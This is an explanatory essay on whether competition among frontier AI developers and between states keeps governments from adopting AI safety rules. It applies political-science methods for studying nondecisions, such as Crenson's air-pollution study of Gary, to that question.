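# Evidence on whether competitive pressure blocks the adoption of AI safety rules

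## The claim and the ways a rule can fail to appear

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and they compete for customers and investment. Many officials in Washington and Beijing also see AI as a contest between their two countries. Researchers, campaigners and some of the developers' own staff argue that this competition keeps governments from adopting safety rules, or even from discussing them. A safety rule is a binding public requirement meant to reduce serious harm from AI systems, such as a duty to test a model before release or to report accidents. A commitment is a company's own promise to do these things, which it can go back on.

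The US federal government relies mostly on commitments, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. In September 2026, the heads of the five companies above and of the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with President Trump (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as safety assessments by auditors. Other governments have gone further. The European Union has its AI Act, several American states have their own laws, and China requires algorithm filings and security assessments for generative AI (Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

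Rivalry does not prevent all rules, so the claim has to be narrower than its slogans. Competitive pressure is the loss that a developer or country expects from moving more slowly than a rival. The testable claim is a counterfactual one, that some government would have adopted a safety rule, or a stricter one, if that pressure had been weaker. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) relays a broader verdict, that every major power chose innovation over safety. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that competitive pressure was the cause, because governments can make the same choice for reasons unrelated to a rival.

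The "or even from discussing them" part of the claim is about the agenda, the issues that officials are actively considering for a decision. Political scientists call it a nondecision when someone keeps an issue off the agenda or suppresses it before a decision. This part of the claim is hard to defend for the US Congress at the end of 2026. AP lists proposals there for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. The claim could still hold for earlier years, other governments, or particular rules that nobody has proposed.

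### Three rivalries

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Because the risk comes from slowing down alone, a law that binds every domestic competitor equally removes much of it. A developer under heavy competitive pressure may therefore want such a law.

That remedy is missing between countries. An American statute does not bind a developer in China, so the worry about falling behind remains even if the statute treats all domestic firms equally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that regulation can sometimes contain a race within a state, but that this is much harder between states. Rivalry between countries also feeds the race argument, the public claim that a safety rule should fail because it would let a rival, usually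 China, get ahead. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, dispute that the contest with China is a race and argue that it is not worth running. They may be right, but competitive pressure is an *expected* loss, so officials who wrongly expect one will still act on it.

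Jurisdictions also compete to host companies, and the rival they fear may be a friendly neighbor rather than China. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game in which governments compete for AI entrepreneurs and investment while companies exploit the differences between them. A race to the bottom occurs when jurisdictions weaken their rules one after another to win business, while regulatory chill occurs when a single government holds back a rule because it fears losing business or facing a costly challenge. In August 2024, while California's legislature was still considering a bill on catastrophic AI harms, eight Democratic members of Congress sent the governor a letter, quoted by the AI Now Institute, expressing concern for "the innovation economy of California".

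*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) asserts that safety rules in one country push development into less cautious ones. Whether that happens depends on what the rule covers. A company can escape a rule on training models by training them elsewhere, but a rule on what it sells is harder to escape, because the company must comply or give up the market. Lancieri and colleagues point to Apple, which switched its chargers to USB-C worldwide after the EU required the change. Competition between countries to host AI development should therefore discourage rules on development more than rules on sale.

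In practice people conflate the rivalries. In a 2025 submission to the White House, which Abiri quotes, Anthropic warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas and that this put the country's technological leadership at risk. The warning was about electricity supply, not safety rules, but it combines competition for hosting with competition between nations. Anyone coding such documents would have to decide which of the two to count it as evidence of.

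### Careless developers and absent rules

Much of the evidence people cite for the claim is about how developers behave rather than whether rules are adopted. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds, and "competitive dynamics" ranked among the most severe. The experts were given a definition of this risk as a race among developers or "state-like actors" that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. The definition does not mention missing laws. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses a near-identical definition and puts inadequate regulation under a separate heading, "governance failure".

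Even if developers cut corners under competition, it does not follow that governments fail to regulate, and corner-cutting is a standard reason for regulating. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a formal model in which firms may prefer a slower and safer race but cannot easily slow down on their own. If one firm can credibly commit to caution, the others should slow down too, and all can end up better off. A binding rule is one way to make such a commitment credible.

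Anthropic has behaved roughly as this reasoning would predict. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the company took its own draft bill to Congress in the autumn of 2026. The draft would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on November 30 with an outline that includes a possible 60- to 90-day wait before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* notes that Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. So the same man, in the same essay, accepts the race argument against one rule and asks for several others. (He also wrote that Anthropic already does many of these things,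 so the law would presumably cost it less than it would cost its competitors.)

The expert survey weakly supports the same conclusion. Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics within five years at 16.6%. Their estimate fell to about 7% for a scenario in which companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, one of the largest drops for any risk. The experts evidently thought someone could restrain a competitive industry, but the scenario combines company and government efforts, so the drop doesn't measure what rules alone would achieve.

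For competition to block safety rules, it must do more than make developers careless. The pressure on companies must also reach the people who write laws. Even the effect on developers has to be shown case by case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable products can all change the result.

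### Where a rule can fail

A proposal can fail at nine points, and the public record is far richer for some of them than for others.

| Point of failure | What the public record holds |
|---|---|
| Nobody conceives the rule | Nothing |
| Someone raises it, nobody drafts it | Speeches, reports, outlines |
| Someone drafts it, nobody introduces it | A discussion draft, if its sponsors publish one; otherwise leaks |
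| It dies in committee | Text, sponsors and dates, often with no vote and no stated reason |
| An executive vetoes it | The text, the votes and usually a message giving reasons |
| The legislature enacts a weaker version | Successive texts that anyone can compare |
| The legislature delays it | A new start date |
| A federal law preempts it | The federal text, and any court filings |
| The government repeals it | The old rule, the repealing act and often a justification |

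Many proposals have no legislative text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions a roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, that calls for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Drafts are made public only some of the time. Two House members, one from each party, published theirs before introducing anything, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. A Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let Washington block unsafe models became public in September through a Reuters story, which *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized. If nobody had talked to a reporter and the negotiators had then given up, an outsider today would find no sign that the idea had reached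 the drafting stage.

Once a bill is formally introduced, the records improve, but they mostly cover what happened rather than why. A Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports failed in the state senate in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) links the failure to a hostile letter from the administration, while Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, writes that the sponsor withdrew the bill. Both accounts can be true. Without the letter, there would be very little evidence of why the bill failed.

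A bill's failure is also weak evidence on its own, because most bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is about 12%, across AI bills of every kind. Anyone who blames competitive pressure for a particular bill's failure has to explain why the bill would otherwise have passed.

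Weakened rules are easier to study because the draft can be compared with the final version. China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI included a blanket requirement for licensing in advance. The final version dropped that requirement but kept the content rules and security assessments. Abiri cites scholars who attribute such leniency to the race with America, though he concedes that Beijing's deliberations are opaque and that outsiders must infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions.

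The last three points of failure come after enactment: delay, preemption and repeal. Utah's legislature made an ordinary delay when it moved the start of a law on social media data to July 2027. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, has so far been threatened more than carried out for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado then rewrote its 2024 AI Act before any judge had ruled on the suits against it, and a privacy group says the replacement removes many safety and testing requirements. Governments tend to give reasons for a repeal. When Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, the White House made the race argument in an official document, calling the order's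 requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership.

### Three routes from rivalry to a missing rule

In the most familiar account, companies under competitive pressure lobby against rules and officials give way. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group on AI risk, makes this charge in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. He says the companies stalled broad regulation for years and so brought the race on themselves. Proving the charge requires showing both that competitive pressure caused the lobbying and that the lobbying caused the outcome, and either may be untrue. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill. Its stated worry was a "fragmented regulatory environment" rather than competition from rivals, and the governor signed the bill anyway.

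A rule can also fail to appear without lobbying, when officials hold back a proposal because they expect a powerful party to object. Political scientists call this "anticipated reactions." Chatham House, the London policy institute, attributes the EU's retreat from technology regulation partly to industry pressure and partly to fears of an American backlash. Industry pressure may leave letters and meeting records, but there may be no evidence of such fears unless an official admits to them.

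The remaining possibility is that officials weigh a rule themselves and conclude that it would make their country lose its lead. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that in October 2026 the Republican congressman Brett Guthrie rejected a pause on the grounds that "China's not going to stop". He also said he opposed congressional inaction, and he supported requiring developers to keep a "kill switch" for dangerous systems. That looks like a considered judgment, since Guthrie compared two kinds of rule, thought one too damaging in competition with a foreign rival, and backed the other. Competitive pressure did count against a rule here, but calling that obstruction would confuse a decision one dislikes with a failure to decide.

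Abiri thinks the officials' considered judgment is wrong, because AI capabilities spread so fast that a lead gained through deregulation soon disappears. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But the officials' belief could have kept a rule from passing whether or not Abiri is right about the policy. The origin of that belief is a harder problem. If officials fear China because companies have spent years telling them to, then the lobbying route and the judgment route partly overlap, and a legislator's sincerity can't show which one blocked the rule.

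### Explanations that need no rival

Governments leave many industries unregulated even without competitive pressure. Lancieri and colleagues give three reasons a government might decline to regulate AI: it thinks the harm is low, companies have captured the regulator, or enforcement costs too much. Any of these could apply even if the country had no foreign competitor and only one AI company.

Ordinary dislike of compliance costs is the explanation most easily mistaken for competitive pressure, because the same lobbyists voice both. A company with no rivals anywhere would still rather not pay for audits. Keith reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December 2026 that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most. That complaint would apply even if China had no AI industry.

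Ideology can also keep a rule from being adopted. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, and AP describes him as valuing AI for two reasons, global competition and its role as an engine of the stock market. A legislator who also votes against new rules for banks and power plants could vote against one for AI even without a foreign threat. How officials treat industries that aren't in a race is therefore useful evidence about how much the race matters.

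Scientific uncertainty gives even officials who are willing to regulate a reason to wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules based on limited evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public unprotected. Current tests do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release, and developers keep much of what they know private.

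Congress also fails to pass things that most of its members want. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found that lawmakers faced mounting pressure to act but agreed little on what to do. Some of the gridlock is parochial. Lau and colleagues relay a report that incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

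Disputes over federal and state power can block a rule that both parties support. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a House bill that included audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. By November 2026, Trahan was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the bill fails over this dispute, competition with China will have played little part.

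Finally, a rule may fail to appear because the technology is new and legislatures are slow. Models improve from month to month, while major laws take years to draft and negotiate. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. This explanation partly overlaps with the claim, because developers who hurry to keep up with rivals also widen the gap that legislators have to close. To that extent, competitive pressure indirectly causes some of the delay that seems to come from the technology's newness.

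## Methods for studying issues that never reach a decision

Political scientists have debated since the early 1960s how to explain why some issues never reach a decision. They worked mostly on American cities, and the debate began over who ran them. Sociologists such as Floyd Hunter reported that small elites ran them. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, objected that nobody had checked this against actual decisions. His proposed test, quoted in *Power* (Lukes, 2005), was to define the supposed elite, collect important decisions on which its preferences ran against everyone else's, and see whether it regularly got its way. Dahl applied this approach to New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961). Different groups prevailed on urban renewal, schools and party nominations, so he concluded that no single elite governed the city. Scholars who shared this view became known as pluralists.

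### Power that leaves no vote behind

Dahl's test covers only questions that somebody put up for decision. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that it therefore captures only one side of power. In their view, a group has power when it wins an open fight, but also to the extent that it creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of a conflict. They borrowed the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase "mobilization of bias" for the values, procedures and institutions that regularly favor some people's concerns over others'. As Schattschneider put it, "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz called this practice nondecision-making and described it as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues. A researcher who studies only the decisions may therefore find plenty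 of disagreement, but only about safe issues.

Bachrach and Baratz's best example came from New Haven, Dahl's own city. Its Citizens Action Commission, a group of prominent residents, advised Mayor Richard Lee on urban renewal. The commission neither initiated nor vetoed proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. He also noted that Lee was very good at guessing what the commission would accept. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might instead have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose.

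Raymond Wolfinger, who had watched Lee at work, rejected the idea that the mayor held back proposals for fear of the commission. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), he argues that the commission's silence was one piece of a large body of evidence, and that Lee had converted and co-opted its members. Lee was also bold about urban renewal. By Wolfinger's measure, federal grants for it came to $790.25 per resident in 1966, against an average of $53.51 across all cities. But the size of the program doesn't show what else Lee would have proposed to a different commission. The record of votes and vetoes fits both readings, and only knowledge of what Lee wanted and feared could show which is right.

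The 1963 article defines power more strictly. A power relation exists between A and B when they disagree over values or a course of action and B complies with A's wishes for fear that A will take away something B values more than what B would gain by refusing. B must also understand what A expects and believe that A would carry out the threat. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a sentry who points his gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. If the man stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference, and the sentry exercised authority rather than power. An official who shelves a rule because he accepts the industry's reasoning is in the soldier's position, though the public record may look the same as if he had acted out of fear.

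The "rule of anticipated reactions", a phrase Bachrach and Baratz credit to the political theorist Carl Friedrich, makes the record even harder to interpret. If a president sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass, all his bills will pass, but that doesn't give him power over Congress, because he has adjusted to Congress. The New Haven argument applies the same logic to someone who holds back because he anticipates another party's reaction. Any power then belongs to that other party, and a tally of wins and losses will attribute it to the wrong one.

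In a footnote, they add a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases where a person gives way to what he thinks another wants, then finds that he misread it or that no punishment was coming. If an official shelved a rule for fear of an attack that nobody was planning, an investigator who looked for a threat from a company would find none.

Bachrach and Baratz concede that a nondecision is invisible, but they maintain that a researcher can still observe the grievance that people are not pressing and the customs and institutions that discourage them from pressing it. They point to *Small Town in Mass Society*, a study by Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman of a rural community they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious complaints. Nobody had decided anything against them, but they kept their complaints to themselves because they knew the town's rural values, its tradition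 of settling everything by unanimous vote and the scarcity of professionals among its leaders.

Wolfinger concluded from the same book that anticipated reactions in Springdale not only kept some people quiet but also helped others who wanted change. The village board gave in to proposals with enough support because its members feared that a rival slate of candidates would otherwise run against them.

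### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best-known attempt to base research on this argument. Crenson asked why many American cities had not made air pollution a political issue when others had acted on it. Lukes describes the study in detail and treats it as the model for explaining why something did not happen.

Crenson first considered whether the cities that ignored pollution had less of it, or had residents of a kind who cared less about it. He found that neither the level of pollution nor the social characteristics of the population could fully account for the differences in how cities treated the problem.

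He then compared two neighboring steel cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago passed an ordinance to clean its air in 1949, but Gary didn't act until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and the city had a strong party organization. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organization.

US Steel did little in public. By Crenson's account, its reputation for power kept people from raising the issue at all for a long time. When activists did raise it, the company would not take a position. One of them recalled that executives would nod sympathetically, agree that air pollution was terrible, and then do nothing either way. "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" he said. The issue finally got onto the political agenda largely because state or federal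 authorities threatened to act, and even then the company influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it. Lukes slightly overstates the case when he writes that US Steel did all this without entering the political arena. He quotes Crenson as saying only that the company "seldom intervened directly".

US Steel may not have exercised power over Gary under the strict conditions for power set out in 1963, which require the party making a demand to communicate it clearly. Gary's activists complained that the company would not say what it wanted. Crenson's case makes sense only under a looser definition of power, in which people can yield to a demand they have worked out for themselves.

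Comparing two cities that differ in both their companies and their parties cannot establish which difference mattered, so Crenson used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power. A strong party organization generally hindered the issue too, since clean air provides few of the specific favors that party machines trade in. But where industry had a strong reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to advance. Crenson attributed this to the party's wish to bargain for industry's influence. Gary had both a strong party and an industry with a reputation for power. If it followed this pattern, its party should have helped the issue advance, so the company is the more likely cause of the delay.

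Dirty air was also less likely to survive as an issue where industry said nothing about it. Counting letters, meetings and testimony can therefore be a poor measure of corporate pressure, because a silent company would score zero in the cities where the issue did worst.

Crenson also found that in the 51 cities, leaders concerned with business and industrial development tended to ignore pollution. He took this pattern as evidence that issues can crowd each other out, whereas pluralists had assumed that they rise and fall independently. This is the finding closest to the claim that competitive pressure blocks rules, because a city preoccupied with development is often competing with other cities for employers. But a shortage of jobs might lead a city both to talk constantly about growth and to care less about its air, without the talk about growth crowding out pollution.

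A weakness of the interviews is that leaders may call industry powerful partly because they have watched demands on it fail. The issue's failure would then have helped create the reputation that is supposed to explain it. Inaction on pollution may also have an explanation that doesn't involve reputation. As Crenson himself argued, the costs of pollution control fall on a few companies while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone, so the opposition will usually be stronger than the support.

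### Three critics

The pluralist Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes at length, had already questioned in 1963 whether anyone could do this kind of research. Polsby wrote that for every event that occurs, there must be "an infinity of alternatives" that did not. Gary also failed to build a subway in the 1950s, for example, and that needs no explanation. Researchers therefore have to choose which non-events to explain. Polsby would accept outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get. If they had pursued those outcomes openly, he thought, Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of detecting them. He would not accept a list drawn up by outside observers without regard to what residents wanted, because the observers would find whatever they were looking for. He objected for the same reason to scholars who assign "real" interests to people who deny having them.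 If an analyst can dismiss what people say and do as mistaken, no behavior could prove the analyst wrong.

Polsby's standard for picking non-events is good, but his method for finding them is weaker because it works only when people openly pursue what they want. Springdale's school administrators had a definite grievance but hid it, so a study of the town's public disputes would have missed it.

One of Wolfinger's three objections to the idea of nondecisions was that it rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life. Some of his examples are evidence against the view that a watchful elite suppresses threats. In "Middletown", the Indiana city that Robert and Helen Lynd studied in the 1930s, a very wealthy family took no part in civic affairs. In Seattle, a researcher identified a "power structure" of big businessmen, most of whom favored a proposed right-to-work law, which would have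 weakened unions. They were afraid to say so in public, and the measure failed.

People with a grievance also do not always protest, even when nobody stops them. Wolfinger cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that staying at home can be rational because one person's participation barely changes a campaign's chances of success. A researcher therefore cannot assume that every quiet population has been suppressed.

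Wolfinger also argued that the research requires data that are hard or impossible to get. Bachrach and Baratz had partly admitted this in their later book *Power and Poverty* (1970), where they wrote that direct questioning would achieve little, since the people involved might be unaware of what had happened, want to conceal it or be preoccupied with their defeat. The book reports their field research in Baltimore, which included a sample survey of residents. Wolfinger complained that they barely mentioned its findings, although they had recommended studying the views of everyone concerned.

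Wolfinger's last charge was that even the data researchers can collect do not support sensible conclusions about who has power. Suppose a theory predicts that people left to themselves would demand clean air, and they make no such demand. Either somebody exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and researchers cannot tell which from their silence. By 1970 the definition of a nondecision had also widened to include any decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger thought this would count as a nondecision every time the decision-maker wins. Bachrach and Baratz even counted a Baltimore business association's warm support for racial integration, on the grounds that it helped sustain a split between middle-class and militant Black residents. If hostility and support can both count as suppression, it is hard to imagine what evidence would count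 against a claim of suppression.

Wolfinger wrote that no scholar had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. Crenson's book, published the same year, partly answers the objection about data by showing that a researcher could collect evidence on what had kept at least one issue down. It is harder to tell whether hidden power kept an issue down or the theory is mistaken. Crenson's comparison of cities reduces this problem, because people in East Chicago, who were much like those in Gary, did want cleaner air, but it does not remove it.

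In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) argued that Bachrach and Baratz had confused the concept of nondecisions by using one word for both covert control, in which somebody suppresses an issue, and the mobilization of bias, in which customs and institutions do so whether or not anybody intends it. Covert control has a chosen target, whereas the mobilization of bias may hurt anyone, including the people in charge. Debnam accepted that researchers could ask why a community failed to do something, and wrote that intentional inaction is a matter of power. He admired Crenson's ingenuity but complained that the 51 cities in Crenson's study had become "little more than statistical artifacts", without the local context that would show how and why people had held back.

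A recent history of the same policy problem shows why his distinction matters. Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, compares two densely populated industrial states where officials feared that strict rules would drive businesses elsewhere. New Jersey set up a statewide program in 1954. Ohio had pioneered smoke control decades earlier but had no state agency for air pollution until 1967. Szymanski traces Ohio's delay to its early start. Its cities already had smoke agencies with established relationships to industry, and politicians worked around them until the federal government forced a statewide approach, whereas New Jersey could build an agency almost from scratch.

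Businesses opposed the rules in both states, and a researcher who had studied only Ohio could easily have blamed the whole delay on that opposition. Because officials in both states feared losing businesses, that fear poorly explains why one state acted thirteen years before the other. It may still have weakened the rules in both states. To test this, Szymanski would have needed a similar state whose officials had no such fear.

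### What a claim about inaction has to prove

Lukes thinks Polsby and Wolfinger concluded too much from a practical difficulty. It may be hard, or in a given case impossible, to show that somebody exercised power, but it does not follow that nobody did. Nor is the difficulty evidence that somebody did.

He then sets out what a proof would require. To say that A exercised power over B is to say that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently. Every such claim therefore contains a counterfactual, including Dahl's claims about open conflicts. In an open conflict, if B campaigned for a law and A defeated it, B's campaign shows what B would have chosen. Without an open conflict, the researcher has to find other grounds for believing that B would have acted, and must also identify how A prevented it.

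Lukes credits Crenson with meeting both requirements. There is good reason to expect that people would rather not be poisoned, and Crenson documents how US Steel's reputation and evasiveness kept Gary from acting on that preference. Lukes acknowledges that Gary was an easy case. Hardly anyone disputes that being poisoned is bad, the residents' preference was more than plausible, and comparable cities with weaker industry had acted sooner or with less trouble. Other alleged cases may have none of these advantages.

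Even for Gary, he assumes that pollution control did not necessarily mean unemployment, and he gives that assumption too little attention. In a city that depended on steel, the fear of losing jobs may have been what divided people. A steelworker who put up with smoke to keep his job was making a choice that he might have defended, and it would be a mistake to call him silenced. East Chicago again provides the best evidence, since its steelworkers faced a similar choice. But the town had several steel companies, so they may have been less afraid of losing any one of them.

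Lukes distinguishes making a difference from merely being sufficient, which matters for claims about competition. Suppose a legislature's dislike of regulation and its fear of a foreign rival were each enough to kill a bill. Removing only one would not have saved the bill. Under the counterfactual definition of the claim about AI rules, competitive pressure therefore did not block it, even if its opponents often mentioned China.

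Lukes also reserves the word "power" for cases in which somebody could have acted differently, because saying who holds power assigns responsibility. Competition may not fit that description, since perhaps no single company or country could end it. Researchers can therefore claim that competitive pressure blocked a safety rule without naming anyone responsible, but they still need to show what would have happened without the pressure and how the pressure prevented it.

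Lukes disagrees with Bachrach and Baratz, who by 1970 held that a researcher who finds no grievance, open or hidden, has to presume genuine consensus. He argues that the most effective use of power is to keep people from having grievances by shaping what they want. He knows this invites Polsby's complaint about analysts who overrule their subjects, so he looks for indirect evidence in what people do when control weakens. His examples include the reactions of Czechs when controls relaxed in 1968, and the Indian Untouchables who converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, religions that preached equality. He concedes that such evidence can never be conclusive.

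### An Appalachian valley over time

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) looks for similar evidence in the history of the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area that crosses parts of Kentucky and Tennessee. Gaventa asked why people living with glaring inequality stayed quiet when one might have expected upheaval, and argued that only the history of the valley's power relationships could explain this.

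The book follows that history in order. Gaventa starts with the industrial companies that shaped the valley, then covers the union protests of 1929 to 1933 and how they were put down, before turning to the valley of his own day. The chapters on that period cover its culture, its voting, the issues and non-issues of its local politics, and a reform movement within the miners' union.

This argument depends heavily on the protests. If a community once rebelled and lost, its later quiet is weak evidence of contentment, and people may have learned from the defeat not to try. A researcher who has no comparison city can therefore use an earlier period instead. This comparison is looser than the one between Gary and East Chicago, because much besides people's willingness to protest changes over decades. Workers move away, industries shrink, and the next generation may want different things.

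Researchers also need to check whether an apparent lack of conflict is real. Gaventa (2019) returned to the subject in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* and criticized commentators who saw only support for Donald Trump in the region and missed its widespread resistance, past and present. An outsider who relies on national news can easily record an issue as absent when local people have been fighting about it for years.

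### How officials keep an issue away

Later scholars paid more attention to the tactics people use against an unwelcome issue. *Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997), edited by Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross, describes a range of them. The easiest is to avoid the issue, for example by refusing to admit that a problem exists. If that fails, opponents can attack the people raising it, or placate them with a symbolic gesture such as a committee. Threats and legal or economic retaliation take more resources and carry more risk. US Steel's nodding executives used one of the easier tactics. The more demanding tactics usually leave better records, so the best-documented cases of agenda denial may be those in which the easier tactics were not enough.

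Researchers on policy inaction study why officials do nothing. In *Inaction and Public Policy* (2019), Allan McConnell and Paul 't Hart distinguish five reasons. Officials may calculate that inaction is the best course, hold an ideology that favors it, be left no choice by other actors, lack the means to act, or not have noticed the problem. Competitive pressure could influence the officials' own calculation, or it could lead other actors to resist, such as legislators who fear losing investment.

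Officials sometimes delay decisions to protect themselves. In survey experiments, American local officials were more likely to delegate or postpone a decision when every outcome would anger somebody, because they expected the losers to blame them less. A legislator caught between worried parents and a large employer might send a bill to a study commission for the same reason, even if no rival city or country were involved.

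### A working checklist

Taken together, these arguments give five things to look for before accepting that some pressure kept a rule from being made.

1. A known harm. This narrows Polsby's infinity of non-events to failures worth explaining. The harm must have been known at the time, since officials cannot suppress a problem that nobody has recognized. In Gary, people could see and smell it. Where the harm is partly a forecast, as with the most serious risks from AI, officials who doubt the forecast have a reason of their own not to act.

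2. Evidence that people wanted action. Petitions, polls, draft bills and private complaints all qualify. A researcher's opinion about what people ought to have wanted does not, and neither does a poll that asks about safety without mentioning what it might cost. The evidence for Gary is good for the years when activists were campaigning and thinner for the years before.

3. A comparison case. This can be a similar place where the suspected pressure was weaker, or the same place at another time. It should differ from the case under study in as little else as possible. East Chicago is a good match for Gary apart from its party organization, and the 51 cities help to deal with that.

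4. A mechanism. Somebody has to show how the pressure reached the people who would have raised or decided the issue. A threat, a letter or a canceled meeting would do. So would an official's testimony that he dropped a proposal because he expected a company to object, although he might have misjudged the company. Without such evidence, a correlation between powerful industries and missing rules could have several causes.

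5. Rival explanations, tested. It is not enough to list them. Each one predicts something, and the researcher has to check whether it happened. If low pollution explained inaction, the inactive cities should have had cleaner air, and Crenson found that this could not account for the pattern. Szymanski's inherited agencies are the kind of explanation that a study focused on corporate power would tend to miss.

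Few cases will satisfy all five. If the mechanism is missing, a researcher may still be able to say that a pressure mattered without knowing how. A missing comparison is worse, because the researcher may have a harm, a frustrated public and a company with strong reasons to object, and still not know whether the rule would have passed without the company.

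## Why an absent rule is harder to prove than a repealed one

An investigator studying why a government repealed a rule has evidence to start from. The rule's text shows how strict it was. The repeal has a date, so the investigator can look at who met whom in the weeks before it and compare conditions before and after. Whoever signed the repeal usually gave reasons. Those reasons may be a pretext, and the government might have dropped the rule anyway, but historians often deal with such problems.

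An absent rule has no text, so two people who agree that rivalry "blocked regulation" may have different rules in mind. One may be thinking of a duty to publish test results and the other of a license to train large models, and one of those rules might have passed easily while the other had no chance. An absent rule also has no date. A legislature that failed to adopt a rule in 2025 had usually failed to adopt it in 2024 as well, so there is no specific moment to explain. And nobody has to sign anything or give reasons when a rule is not adopted.

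The worst statistical gap is that nobody keeps a list of the rules governments would have made under other conditions. Researchers can calculate the share of rules that governments repeal by dividing the number repealed by the number enacted, both of which are in legal databases. For absent rules they have no denominator, which is Polsby's complaint about the infinity of things that didn't happen, put in statistical terms.

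Studying repeals may not show how often competitive pressure keeps rules from being adopted. Every rule on the books passed despite whatever pressure existed at the time, either because it had strong support or because it threatened nobody important. If pressure had already blocked the weaker proposals, governments may repeal very few of the rules that passed, and a study of repeals will miss most of the effect.

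The contrast is unusually clear in research on investment treaties, because people have tried to count both the rules governments dropped and the ones they never made.

### Rules that companies sued over

Thousands of treaties let a foreign company sue the government of a country where it has invested, before a panel of arbitrators instead of a national court. Lawyers call this investor-state dispute settlement. A company may claim that a ban on a chemical has destroyed the value of its factory. A government that loses must pay compensation, but it can keep the rule. Critics say the risk of a large award deters governments from regulating, an effect known as regulatory chill.

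The risk of a lawsuit is different from competitive pressure, though both give a government a reason not to adopt a rule. Lawsuits are much easier to study than rivalry in AI because each one has a filing date, a named company and eventually an outcome.

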